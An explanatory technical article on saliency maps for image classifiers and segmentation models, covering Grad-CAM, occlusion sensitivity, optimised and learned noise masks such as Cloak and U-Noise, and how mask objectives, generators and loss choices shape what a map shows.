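# Learned noise masks as explanations for image models, and scoring saliency maps by how much of the image can be hidden

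## What a saliency map claims and how Grad-CAM, occlusion and masks make one

A saliency map gives each pixel or region of an image a score that represents how much a trained model's output depends on it. People who build or check image models use these maps because the models, neural networks with millions of learned weights, return answers without reasons. One way to make a saliency map is to learn a noise mask. A training procedure finds where random noise can cover the image without harming the model's output, and the parts left clear count as important. This suggests a way to test any saliency map, which is to hide the parts it marks as unimportant, run the model again and measure how well the model still does.

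The explained model, the one whose decisions need explaining, is usually an image classifier or a segmentation model. An image classifier takes a whole picture and returns a probability for each class, say 0.91 for "seal" and 0.02 for "otter". A segmentation model labels every pixel. For example, it can label each pixel in a CT slice of the abdomen "pancreas" or "not pancreas", and a radiologist can compare the resulting pancreas shape with her own outline.

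The standard score for that comparison is the Dice coefficient, twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas:

$$\text{Dice}(A,B) = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

Dice measures how well two shapes overlap, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical shapes. Suppose the radiologist outlines 80 pixels, the model outlines 100, and 60 pixels lie in both. Dice is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas, which is 120/180, or 0.67. Plain accuracy would be misleadingly high. The model missed 20 pixels and wrongly added 40, yet it labelled 99.9% of a 256 by 256 pixel slice correctly, because nearly all of the slice is obvious background.

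Most of the models in this literature are convolutional networks. Such a network slides small learned filters across the image. Each filter produces a grid, called a feature map, that records how strongly the filter responds at each place. The next layer does the same to these feature maps, and so on. Later layers produce grids with fewer cells and respond to larger things. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) reports that in one network, the second layer responded to corners and edges, the fourth to dog faces and birds' legs, and the fifth to entire objects.

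### What the map asserts

A saliency map is a claim about the model and only indirectly about the picture. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, give the example of a dataset in which polar bears are the only class photographed in snow. A classifier could reach 100% accuracy on that class by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. A saliency map that highlights the snow would then be correct, even though people would expect it to highlight the bear.

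In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 search-engine images of each. It did well on other images from the same search engine, but its accuracy fell to 82% on their test set. The saliency maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The network had learned to distinguish men from women, because 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. A map that highlighted the stethoscopes would have looked more plausible but misled the researchers. They added images of male nurses and female doctors to the training set, keeping the class sizes equal, and accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set.

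Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model uses, and plausibility is how convincing the map looks to a person. The snow map is faithful but implausible. Selvaraju and colleagues think there is a trade-off between the two, because a perfectly faithful explanation would be the full description of the network, which no one can read. Any map compresses that description, so it loses some faithfulness.

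"Depends on" can mean two things. A region is sufficient if the model's output survives when everything else is hidden, and necessary if removing the region changes the output. Dabkowski and Gal use a photograph of seals to show how much these can differ. The smallest sufficient region contains only parts of one face and some whiskers. A person would struggle to name the animal from it, but the classifier is over 90% confident that it is a seal. The smallest region whose removal stops the classifier from recognizing seals is much larger, because it has to include all the evidence for them.

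Redundancy explains the gap, because if either of two seals would be enough for the model, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. When a model needs two cues together, such as a white coat and a stethoscope, both are necessary but neither is sufficient alone. *U-Noise* (2021), the paper that brought learned noise masks to image segmentation, looks for regions that can take noise without hurting the model's performance, so it presents the area left clear as sufficient. Noise over the second seal is no evidence that the model ignores that seal when it can use both.

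Saying that an output depends on a region also means comparing the image with one in which that region is absent. Someone has to choose what replaces the region, such as grey, blur, noise or a plausible background, and most published heatmaps leave this choice unstated. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide credit for a prediction among the parts of the input, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that all such methods depend on assumptions of this kind. They also warn against treating the scores as causal effects. Most methods, including all gradient-based ones, compute associations relative to a chosen reference, and these are causal only under assumptions about the data that studies rarely state.

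### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) uses values from inside the network. It needs a target output and a convolutional layer. The target is usually the raw score $y^c$ for a class $c$, before the final layer turns scores into probabilities. The convolutional layer is usually the last one, which Selvaraju and colleagues chose because its feature maps respond to meaningful object parts and retain some information about where those parts are.

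The image goes through the network once. Backpropagation, the same procedure that trains networks, then gives the gradient of $y^c$ with respect to every cell of every feature map $A^k$ in the chosen layer, that is, how fast the score would rise if that cell's value rose slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each feature map, which leaves a single weight per map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

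It then adds the feature maps together with those weights and sets every negative result to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Grad-CAM enlarges the result to the size of the image using bilinear interpolation, which fills in values between neighbouring cells. It sets negative values to zero because the map is meant to show only what raises the score for class $c$. Negative cells probably belong to other classes in the picture, and when Selvaraju and colleagues left them in, the maps sometimes spread beyond the target object.

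As a toy example, suppose a layer has two feature maps of four cells each. The first map holds the values 4, 0, 2, 0 (left to right, top row first), and its gradients are 2, 0, 0, 0, which average to 0.5. The second map holds 0, 3, 2, 1, and its gradients average to −1. Multiplying each map by its average gradient and adding the results gives 2, −3, −1, −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, which leaves only the top-left cell with a score of 2.

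A Grad-CAM map is coarse because the last convolutional layer is coarse. In VGG-16, a standard classifier that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, that layer's feature maps have 14 by 14 cells. The saliency map therefore has only 196 values for about 50,000 pixels, one for each block of 16 by 16. Interpolation smooths the blocks but adds no information. The map can show that the evidence for "tiger cat" is on the cat, but not that it is on the stripes. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps made from them were much worse at separating one class from another.

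The averaging step also discards the location of each gradient. In the toy example, gradients of 0, 0, 0, 2 would also average to 0.5 and produce the same map, although the score would then depend on the bottom-right cell, where the first feature map is zero. This is often tolerable for a classifier, since a seal is still a seal wherever it appears in the image. It is a bigger problem for segmentation, because the user typically wants to know why the model labelled a particular patch of pixels as pancreas. *Seg-XRes-CAM* (2023) objects that Seg-Grad-CAM, the version of Grad-CAM for segmentation, leaves spatial information unused when it explains a region.

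Despite these faults, Grad-CAM is quick to compute, since it takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass and needs no retraining. It works on almost any convolutional network, whereas its predecessor CAM required a particular architecture, but it does need access to the network's internals. Grad-CAM never hides part of the image to see how the output changes, so its map is a prediction of what the model depends on. Selvaraju and colleagues checked that prediction against occlusion, which does hide parts of the image. Across 2,510 images, the rank correlation was 0.254, which is weak but higher than the 0.168 to 0.220 of the other methods they tried.

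### Occlusion sensitivity

Occlusion sensitivity needs no gradients and no access to the inside of the model. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The score of a position is the drop:

$$S(r) = f(x) - f(x \text{ with a patch over } r)$$

One of their pictures shows a pomeranian with a ball. When the square covers the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" falls sharply and the most likely label becomes "tennis ball". Another shows a car with lettering on it. The strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to the lettering, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong response inside a network is therefore poor evidence that the output depends on it.

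A segmentation model has no single probability to record, so U-Noise runs the model on the occluded image and computes the Dice coefficient between that output and the output on the untouched image. The overlap drops most when the patch covers something that matters to the segmentation.

The cost is one forward pass per position. U-Noise uses a window of 15 by 15 pixels and a stride of 2, meaning that the window moves two pixels at a time. On an image of 256 by 256 pixels, a full window fits at

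$$\left\lfloor \frac{256 - 15}{2} \right\rfloor + 1 = 121$$

positions along each side, so the whole map takes 121 × 121 = 14,641 passes, plus one for the untouched image. The exact count turns on what happens at the edges. Captum's *Occlusion*, a widely used implementation, keeps going until the windows have covered the whole image and lets the last one hang over the border, which gives 122 positions a side and 14,884 passes. MathWorks' *occlusionSensitivity* can instead centre the first window on the corner pixel, and that makes 128 a side and 16,384 passes. Grad-CAM needs about one and a half. In U-Noise's timings occlusion took 201 seconds and Grad-CAM 0.046.

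A larger stride reduces the number of passes but makes the map proportionally coarser. Windows of 15 pixels laid side by side need only 17 × 17 = 289 passes. MathWorks's automatic settings use a window a fifth of the image's width and a stride of a tenth, which takes about a hundred. Even with the smaller stride, the map is blurrier than the stride suggests, because each pixel away from the edges lies under 49 to 64 windows and Captum gives it the average of their scores. Shrinking the window sharpens the map only up to a point, because a patch of three pixels hides so little that the output may not change at all.

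Occlusion is slow, which matters less as computers get faster. Its more serious problem is that it covers only one patch at a time. If a photograph shows two seals and either is enough for the classifier, covering one leaves the score high because the other is still visible. The finished map is therefore nearly blank over both. Detecting this would require covering patches in combination, and even the coarse grid of 17 by 17 patches allows $2^{289}$ combinations, more than $10^{86}$.

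### Masks found by optimisation

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, replaced the sliding patch with a mask that covers the whole image at once. The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how much of that pixel stays visible. In its simplest form the model receives a blend of the image and a fill:

$$\tilde{x} = m \odot x + (1 - m) \odot \text{fill}$$

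where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The blend is smooth in $m$, and so is the network almost everywhere, so backpropagation can supply the direction in which to nudge every mask value at once. Gradient descent then takes the place of the impossible search through combinations. It comes with no guarantee of finding the best mask, only one that small changes cannot improve.

What a mask shows depends on the objective it is optimised for. Fong and Vedaldi describe a deletion game, where the goal is to find the smallest region whose removal makes the class score collapse, and a preservation game, where the goal is to find the smallest region that keeps the score up. These correspond to necessity and sufficiency. Both games penalise the size of the region, because otherwise hiding or keeping the whole image would be a trivial solution.

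They also hid parts of an image to settle a disagreement between methods. For a photograph of a truck, their mask picked out the upper half, while a gradient-based method highlighted the back bumper. Covering a box chosen from the mask cut the "truck" score heavily, but covering the bumper raised it from 0.717 to 0.850. One picture proves little, but the reasoning is sound and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which parts of a truck should matter.

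An optimised mask that is free to take any shape can lower the score with fine, sharp patterns that confuse the network instead of removing evidence, so Fong and Vedaldi had to add constraints to suppress these patterns. Their method also optimises a new mask for each image, which took 300 steps in their experiments. Dabkowski and Gal, working at the same time, instead trained a second network on 250,000 images to take an image and a class and output a mask in one pass. Once trained, this mask generator could process more than a hundred images a second. They argued that confusing patterns would also be harder for it to produce, because a network that serves all images mostly cannot exploit the quirks of a single image, as a mask tuned to that image can. However, the map is now the second network's prediction of what the explained model depends on, and that prediction can be wrong, most likely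 on images unlike those in its training set.

The idea of learning noise came from privacy research. When someone sends a photograph to an online service, the service receives far more information than its task requires. A smile detector, for example, also receives the sender's hair colour and glasses. *Shredder* (2019) addressed this by learning a collection of noise distributions, with a training objective that balances lost information against lost accuracy. The user's device draws samples from these distributions to scramble the data before sending it. Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues (2020), in *Not All Features Are Equal*, then built Cloak, which can work directly on the input pixels.

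Cloak rests on a simple intuition: if a pixel can take noise again and again without harm to the prediction, the prediction does not need that pixel. So Cloak adds random noise to each input feature $i$ and learns the noise scale $\sigma_i$, the standard deviation of that noise, while the classifier stays fixed. The loss that training drives down has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \sigma_i^2\Big) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\text{classification error on the noisy image}\big]$$

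The first term falls as the noise grows, the second rises when noise covers pixels the classifier relies on, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. Mireshghallah and colleagues derive the first term, with some simplification, from an upper bound on mutual information, which measures how much information the noisy image still contains about the original. They also cap each $\sigma_i$, because otherwise unlimited noise on a few harmless pixels could be enough to make the first term low.

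Training starts from almost no noise and ends with most noise scales close to zero or close to the cap, so the exact threshold between "keep" and "hide" makes little difference. Cloak then replaces the hidden features with constants, learned in a second round of training to give the classifier something close to its usual input. With 95.6% of the features hidden, smile detection lost 5.16% in accuracy, while existing classifiers for glasses and hair colour fell almost to chance. An adversary who retrained on the altered images did better. Stopping her required hiding 98.3% of the features, which reduced smile detection accuracy to 78.9%.

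Mireshghallah and colleagues were aiming for privacy, but Cloak's $\sigma_i$ values are effectively a saliency map with the scale reversed, because high values mark what the classifier can do without. Unusually for a saliency map, Cloak learns one set of $\sigma_i$ values and applies it to every image. This is reasonable for portraits, where the mouth is in much the same place from one face to the next, but it suits the pancreas poorly, because its position and shape change between patients and between CT slices.

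*U-Noise* makes Cloak's learned noise depend on the image. It uses a mask generator like Dabkowski and Gal's. Given a CT slice, the generator returns a noise scale for every pixel in a single pass, and it is trained to add as much noise as the segmentation model can tolerate. As in Cloak, high values mark the pixels that receive the most noise and matter least.

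## How a noise mask is trained

In *U-Noise*, training changes only the weights of the mask generator. The model being explained is already trained, and its weights stay frozen because changing them would mean explaining a different model.

Both networks are U-Nets, a kind of convolutional network common in medical imaging. A U-Net shrinks the image in stages, so that its small filters cover more and more of it, then enlarges the result in stages to the original size. Each enlarging stage also receives the feature maps from the shrinking stage of the same size, which restores fine detail lost in the shrinking. The output has one value for every pixel, which suits both noise masks and segmentation.

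### One training step

The generator takes a slice $X$ and returns $B$, a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The procedure stretches these values to a range of noise scales that the user sets in advance:

$$\sigma = \sigma_{\min} + (\sigma_{\max} - \sigma_{\min})\,B$$

With a range of 0.1 to 0.9, for example, a pixel with $B = 0.25$ gets a noise scale of 0.3. Next comes a random number $\varepsilon$ for each pixel, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The procedure multiplies it by the pixel's noise scale and adds the product to the slice:

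$$X' = X + \sigma \odot \varepsilon$$

The explained model then segments the noisy slice $X'$, and the loss compares its output with the target labels. Backpropagation carries the gradient of the loss through the frozen model to the noisy pixels, then to $\sigma$, $B$ and the generator's weights. An optimiser adjusts those weights slightly to lower the loss, and the next step uses new slices and new noise.

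This is possible because the noise is written as a product, which a program can differentiate, whereas it can't differentiate a random draw. If $\varepsilon$ happens to be 1.5, raising $\sigma$ by 0.01 raises the noisy pixel by 0.015, and the frozen model's gradient gives the effect on the loss. Mireshghallah and colleagues had already written Cloak's noise this way. The loss is an average over every possible draw of the noise, which would require many passes per update, but they report that one draw is enough in practice when training on small batches, since each batch uses a new draw.

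The explained model therefore has to supply gradients during training. For models that can only be queried, Mireshghallah and colleagues trained Cloak on a stand-in, fitting the noise to VGG-16 classifiers and then using it on ResNet-18 classifiers for the same tasks. With 33% of the features hidden, smile detection on the ResNet-18 was 91.3% accurate, against 91.8% on untouched photographs. This transfer is useful for privacy but complicates explanation, because a mask that suits two models equally well may describe the task more than it describes either model.

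### What the loss balances

The generator's loss has a cross-entropy term and a noise term:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(X'),\, y\big) - \lambda \log B$$

Here $f$ is the model being explained and $y$ denotes the target labels. Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for giving the right label a low probability. For a single pixel, it is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, so the penalty is 0.11 at a probability of 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5 and 2.30 at 0.1. This term reduces noise wherever noise lowers the probability the model gives the right label.

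The noise term, $-\lambda \log B$, pushes noise up at every pixel. It is zero when $B = 1$ and grows without limit as $B$ approaches 0. Each doubling of $B$ lowers the term by $0.69\lambda$, whether $B$ goes from 0.01 to 0.02 or from 0.4 to 0.8. It pushes hardest at pixels that have almost no noise, and $B$ can't be exactly zero at any pixel, however important that pixel is.

*Enabling Inference Privacy with Adaptive Noise Injection* (Kariyappa, Dia and Qureshi, 2021) offers a reason for using a logarithm. It describes a similar generator, built for privacy, that produces noise for each image. The noise term in its loss is the entropy of the added noise, a measure of how unpredictable the noise is. For normally distributed noise of scale $\sigma$, the entropy is $\ln \sigma$ plus a constant, and if the noise is independent across pixels, the entropies add up. The more entropy the noise has,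 the less the noisy image should reveal about the original. This link is loose because adding noise also changes the entropy of the noisy image, which the loss leaves out.

Tailoring the noise to each image hid more from an adversary than using one fixed mask in an experiment by Kariyappa and colleagues on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The classifier had to tell whether a digit was below five, while the adversary tried to identify the digit itself. With the classifier at 98% accuracy, the adversary was right 48% of the time when the noise came from Kariyappa and colleagues' generator and 97.8% of the time when it came from Cloak's fixed mask.

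But they trained the classifier together with the generator, which is a serious drawback for explanation. In smile detection, their generator kept only the green colour channel. A classifier trained alongside the generator can adapt to green-only images, so the mask shows what that new classifier can work with and gives no evidence about a classifier that existed beforehand. U-Noise avoids this by freezing the model it explains.

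The weight $\lambda$ sets how much segmentation error the generator may cause in exchange for more noise. At $\lambda = 0$ nothing favours noise, and the best generator adds as little as the range allows. When $\lambda$ is very large, noise reaches its maximum everywhere and the map is blank. (In Cloak $\lambda$ multiplies the classification error instead, so raising it there means less noise.)

A badly chosen $\lambda$ can lose a small organ altogether. Take a pancreas of 80 pixels in a slice of 256 by 256, and suppose that both terms are averages over the pixels. If noise lowers the model's probability of "pancreas" from 0.9 to 0.1 on all 80 pixels, the organ has vanished from the output, yet the average cross-entropy rises by only

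$$\frac{80 \times 2.2}{65{,}536} \approx 0.0027$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, doubling $B$ across the slice lowers the loss by 0.0069, which would more than offset the penalty for obscuring the pancreas. The U-Noise paper gives no value for $\lambda$ or the noise range, and the commands in the *U-Noise* repository do not set them either. Anyone applying the method to another organ has to find suitable values and should check the Dice coefficient for each, because the loss can fall even as noise obscures the organ.

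### Two slips in the printed method

The U-Noise paper prints the noise formula with $\sigma_{\min}$ in the wrong place. It appears there as a constant added to the image, when it should scale the noise:

$$X' = X + (\sigma_{\max} - \sigma_{\min})\,B \odot \varepsilon + \sigma_{\min}$$

Adding a constant makes the whole slice slightly brighter but hides nothing. In the example with a range of 0.1 to 0.9, the pixel with $B = 0.25$ would get noise of scale 0.2 and a brightness shift of 0.1, instead of noise of scale 0.3. A pixel with $B = 0$ would get no noise, although the minimum is meant to ensure that every pixel gets some. The two versions agree only when $\sigma_{\min}$ is zero.

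The printed algorithm also updates the generator by adding the gradient of the loss, but minimising the loss requires subtracting it. As printed, the update would drive $B$ towards zero, where $-\lambda \log B$ grows without limit, and the generator would add almost no noise. The published generators do hide parts of the slices, so the wrong sign is probably a printing error.

The results contain no similar evidence that $\sigma_{\min}$ is misplaced. Both corrections are inferred from the method's aim and have not been checked against the training script, `train_noise.py` in the repository, which would settle whether they are right.

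### How much noise a pixel ends up with

A simplified case shows where the two terms of the loss come into balance. It is an illustration and not a result from the U-Noise paper. Take one pixel with noise scale $s$, and let $\sigma_{\min}$ be zero, so that $\log B$ equals $\ln s$ plus a constant. Suppose that noise on this pixel raises the cross-entropy by $h s^2/2$ on average, where $h$ stands for the pixel's sensitivity. Training then minimises

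$$J(s) = \frac{h s^2}{2} - \lambda \ln s$$

The minimum lies where the slope is zero:

$$h s - \frac{\lambda}{s} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{h}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, a sensitive pixel with $h = 4$ gets a noise scale of 0.05, and a robust one with $h = 0.04$ gets 0.5. The first is a hundred times as sensitive but receives a tenth of the noise rather than a hundredth, so the map understates the difference between them. The noise does the same damage at both pixels, because at the minimum $h s^2/2$ equals $\lambda/2$ for every pixel, here 0.005.

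The term $h s^2/2$ comes from a Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near the clean image by a linear and a quadratic part. *Noise Regularization for Conditional Density Estimation* (2019) derives this for small random noise on data points. The linear part averages to zero because the noise is as often positive as negative, and the quadratic part averages to half the curvature times the variance of the noise. The sensitivity $h$ is therefore the curvature of the loss, or how fast its slope changes as the pixel changes. Grad-CAM uses the slope itself, which the averaging removes, so a noise mask and a Grad-CAM map can differ even when neither contains a mistake.

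The approximation holds only for small noise. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) derives the same expansion for noise on a network's weights and bounds the error by the average cube of the noise vector's length. The same derivation applies to noise on pixels. Doubling the noise makes the quadratic part four times as large and the bound on the error eight times as large. Because the vector's length combines the noise on all pixels, an amount that seems moderate for one pixel becomes very large across the slice. Noise of scale 0.5 on each of 65,536 pixels has a length of about 0.5 × √65,536 = 128.

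A mask that hides most of a picture is thus well outside the range where the square-root rule is reliable. A confident model may have an almost flat loss around the clean image, which makes $h$ close to zero, and still fail completely under heavy noise. Training adds real noise and measures the real loss rather than using the approximation, so its masks can be sound even where the rule fails, but squaring their values there does not give reliable sensitivities.

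The rule also requires $h$ to be positive. If noise on a pixel does no harm, or helps by breaking up a misleading pattern, the noise level rises to the cap, $\sigma_{\max}$. The cap also affects robust pixels, whose $h$ is positive but small. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and a cap of 0.4, every pixel with $h$ below 0.0625 ends up at exactly 0.4, so the map cannot be used to rank them.

Interactions between pixels cause a different kind of failure. The noise on one pixel is independent of the noise on the next, so the curvature terms that link pairs of pixels average out, and each pixel is left with its own $h$. Now suppose two pixels carry the same evidence, and the loss rises only when noise hits both, by $k s_1^2 s_2^2$ on average. Each pixel alone has $h = 0$, so the rule would put unlimited noise on both and destroy the evidence. Actual training would minimise

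$$k s_1^2 s_2^2 - \lambda \ln s_1 - \lambda \ln s_2$$

which depends only on the product $s_1 s_2$. With $k = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.01$ the best product is 0.1. Noise scales of 0.1 and 1 achieve it, and so do 1 and 0.1, or 0.32 on each. One training run could mark the left pixel as important and another the right, with equal justification. The photograph with two seals poses the same problem on a larger scale.

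All of this assumes that the noise term is a sum or average of separate logarithms, one per pixel, as in the loss of Kariyappa and colleagues. The U-Noise paper does not specify how it combines $\log B$ over the pixels. Cloak instead takes the logarithm of the average variance, which gives noisier pixels a stronger upward push. For two pixels with noise scales of 0.1 and 1, separate logarithms give each an upward push of $1/s$, which is 10 for the quiet pixel and 1 for the noisy one. Cloak's version gives $2s_i/\sum_j s_j^2$, or about 0.2 and 2.

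So Cloak's loss favours pixels that already have a lot of noise. In the simplified case, pixels with $h$ below some threshold go to the cap and the rest go to zero. This fits the scales that Mireshghallah and colleagues observed, nearly all of which were close to zero or the cap. A middling value in a noise map may therefore mean unfinished training under Cloak's loss, but middling importance under the other version.

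The choice between a sum and an average also affects $\lambda$. If the loss summed the logarithms with $\lambda = 0.01$, the allowance of 0.005 per pixel would total 328 over the whole slice. By comparison, a model that gave both classes a probability of 0.5 at every pixel would have an average cross-entropy of only 0.69. A sum needs a $\lambda$ tens of thousands of times smaller than an average does, so even a published value would be of little use to a reader who didn't know which one the loss used.

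### The pancreas experiment

The CT scans in the U-Noise experiment come from the pancreas task of the Medical Segmentation Decathlon, a public collection of labelled medical scans. The model being explained has 34 million parameters and took about five hours to train on an NVIDIA 2070 Super, a graphics card made for gaming, according to the *U-Noise* repository. The three generators are far smaller, and each trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the training slices, in batches of eight.

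| Network | Parameters | Times it halves the image | Approximate width of view, in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small generator | 10,000 (or 28,000) | 1 | 20 |
| Medium generator | 130,000 | 2 | 50 |
| Large generator | 537,000 | 3 | 110 |
| Explained model | 34 million | 4 | 220 |

The width of view is the part of the slice that can affect the output at one pixel. These widths follow from the layers listed in the repository, if the networks use the usual 3 by 3 pixel filters. The paper lists 10,000 parameters for the small generator, while the repository lists 10K in one place and 28K in another. Counting the weights layer by layer gives 28,000 for this generator and 130,000 and 537,000 for the other two, so 28,000 is probably right.

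*U-Noise* found that when generators were trained from scratch, the larger ones did worse, judged by how well the explained model still segmented slices with their noise added. This happened even though larger generators draw on more of the slice and have many more weights for learning what the explained model relies on. They did well only if they were first trained on the segmentation task. In this pretraining, a network of the same shape as the generator learns from labeled slices to outline the pancreas, and its weights become the generator's starting point.

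The large generator had enough capacity to produce masks at least as good as the small one's, because a deeper U-Net can in principle reproduce a shallower one by ignoring its extra stages. Its poor results mean that either training failed to find such masks, or the generator learned noise patterns that suited the training slices but did not carry over to new ones. Comparing its loss on training and new slices would show which. Pretraining could help in both cases, because it supplies features that already respond to the pancreas.

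However, the comparison may be flawed. The repository's commands set a learning rate of 0.001 for the pretrained generators but use the script's default for the others. Unless that default is also 0.001, the two groups differ in more than their starting weights. Pretrained generators also get extra training on the labels. The repository's download list marks the weights of the large generator and all three pretrained ones as still to do, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the comparison.

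Even so, the explained model was the same every time, so the result confirms that a learned map depends on the generator as well as on the explained model. A poor map may therefore be due to a poorly trained generator.

The small generator is also limited because its 20-pixel-wide window shows brightness and texture but not where in the abdomen a patch lies, except near the edge of the slice. If two patches look the same in that window, they get the same noise, even when the explained model depends on one and ignores the other. In the simplified case, two pixels with $h = 4$ and $h = 0.04$ that have to share a noise scale would both get $\sqrt{0.01/2.02} \approx 0.07$, which is close to the 0.05 that suits the sensitive pixel and far from the 0.5 that suits the robust one. The small generator will tend to mark too much as important, because hiding a needed patch raises the loss more than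 leaving an unneeded one clear.

Pretraining makes a different error more likely, because a generator that starts out as a pancreas segmenter can find the organ without the explained model and may simply outline it. Its map would then look sensible to a radiologist whether or not the explained model uses that tissue. One safeguard is to train several generators, with different sizes and starting weights, for the same explained model. Where their maps disagree, the difference comes from the generators or from evidence that the explained model can replace with other parts of the image, and a single map would show neither.

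## What to preserve, how to hide and how to limit the mask

Other methods differ from U-Noise in which output they preserve, whether they train a generator, how they hide pixels, how they limit the clear area and whether they freeze the explained model. Sarpong and Commey trace many disagreements between maps to choices of this kind. They cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind a map.

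### The output to preserve

The loss in *U-Noise* compares the output on the noisy slice with the true labels, even where the explained model gets them wrong. Suppose a pixel lies in the pancreas but the model gives "pancreas" a probability of only 0.05. The cross-entropy for that pixel is 3.00. If noise on a misleading patch nearby raised the probability to 0.5, the cross-entropy would fall to 0.69, so training favours adding the noise. If the loss instead used the model's own answer, "not pancreas", as the target, the same noise would raise the cross-entropy from 0.05 to 0.69, and training would tend to leave the patch clear.

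A map for the true label shows what supports the right answer and can hide the patch that caused a mistake. The choice between the true label and the model's own answer hardly matters for a model that is nearly always right, but it matters a great deal to someone investigating an error. The model's own answer is also easier to use as a target, because no radiologist has to label the slices.

*Activation Matching for Explanation Generation* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) took the second route with a ResNet-18 classifier. The classifier had labelled a wooden toilet seat "paint brush", and the mask kept almost nothing but the decorative print on the seat. Preserving the true label would not have required keeping the print. For a stinkhorn mushroom labelled "goldfish", the mask kept parts of the background along with the fungus. These are a few selected pictures without measurements, so they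 show what this target can reveal but not how often the masks are right.

Whoever designs the mask also has to decide whether to match the model's original output or maximise it. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) maximises the score of the correct class. In one of its examples, the image scored higher with 15% of it visible than with all of it visible. Hiding the rest had probably removed evidence against the class, and a map made this way does not show that such evidence existed.

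*What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) introduces SEAMS, a method that instead tries to match the original output. It penalises the squared difference between the outputs on the partly hidden image and the original image, so a rise counts against the mask as much as an equal fall. In one example, the classifier gave a photograph of a sundae a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". With a budget of about 1.5% of the image for each mask, the ice cream mask covered the white scoop and the chocolate sauce mask covered the brown drizzle.

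Some networks learn from unlabelled pictures and have no classes to preserve. They return an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the image for use in other tasks. In *Finding NEM-U*, Møller, Igel and colleagues (2024) built a mask generator for such networks that preserves the direction of the embedding, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. For one picture of animals, the mask for a network trained on labels covered the ears and face. Among the networks trained without labels, the mask for DINO covered the whole of every animal, and the masks for SwAV and SimCLR included background.

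Preserving an embedding usually takes more pixels than preserving a class. In SEAMS, with a small vision transformer (a network that cuts the image into patches and computes a list of numbers for each), the budget averaged 1.7% of the image for a class probability and 8.6% for the embedding. These averages cover only ten images. SEAMS also uses the same size penalty for a single probability as for an embedding of 384 numbers, so part of the gap may come from the different scales of error.

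The target may also affect how a mask treats repeated objects. SEAMS masks tend to cover only one or a few strawberries in a basketful, because those are enough to identify the class. Suhail and colleagues preserve the classifier's internal activations at five layers as well as its label, and got a separate region for each otter in a group. The two methods differ in other ways, but it makes sense that preserving more of the network's response requires more of the image.

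A mask that preserves the model's embedding, which is a richer target than its final output, can still hide important parts of the image. On a standard set of test photographs, Møller and colleagues' masks for SwAV kept 23% of the image on average, and the embedding of that part had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the original. The embedding of the hidden part alone had a similarity of 0.95. An embedding can also contain details that the final decision ignores, so the model's final output is the better target for explaining a diagnosis.

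### One image at a time or a trained generator

A mask optimised for a single image avoids the errors of a second network but can exploit quirks of the explained model. When Fong and Vedaldi let a deletion mask take any shape, the optimisation produced swirls along the rim of a cup. In another picture, it added sharp patterns to the sky when it should have covered a pole.

Their constraints make such patterns harder to form. The optimiser adjusts a 28 by 28 grid, which the method enlarges eightfold in each direction and blurs, so 784 values control about 50,000 pixels. A second penalty grows with the difference between neighbouring values. At each step, the method also randomly shifts the mask by a few pixels relative to the image, so that patterns that depend on exact alignment stop working.

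Fong and colleagues build the smoothness into the mask itself. Ordinary smoothing has the drawback that it also fades the parts that should stay fully visible. With weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, a row of values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0 becomes 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0. Their version gives each pixel the largest weighted value in its neighbourhood instead of the average. With weights of 0.5, 1 and 0.5, the row becomes 0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0, which has soft edges but still a fully visible centre. (In practice they use a slightly softened maximum, because a strict one passes gradients to too few pixels.)

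SEAMS works at full resolution and relies more on variation. At each step it makes four partly hidden versions of the image and randomly crops, rotates, shifts and recolours them before passing them to the model. The mask has to preserve the model's original output despite these changes.

A full SEAMS run of 2,000 steps takes about 40 seconds per image on a consumer graphics card. Trędowicz and colleagues also tried a setup that combines three masks, which took 49 seconds with 500 steps and 4.9 seconds with 50. The shorter run did better in one test, where the class probability with the top 10% of pixels visible was 79.6%, compared with 73.1% for the longer run. More optimisation therefore does not necessarily improve the ranking. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that longer runs concentrate the mask on fewer pixels and leave the rest unranked.

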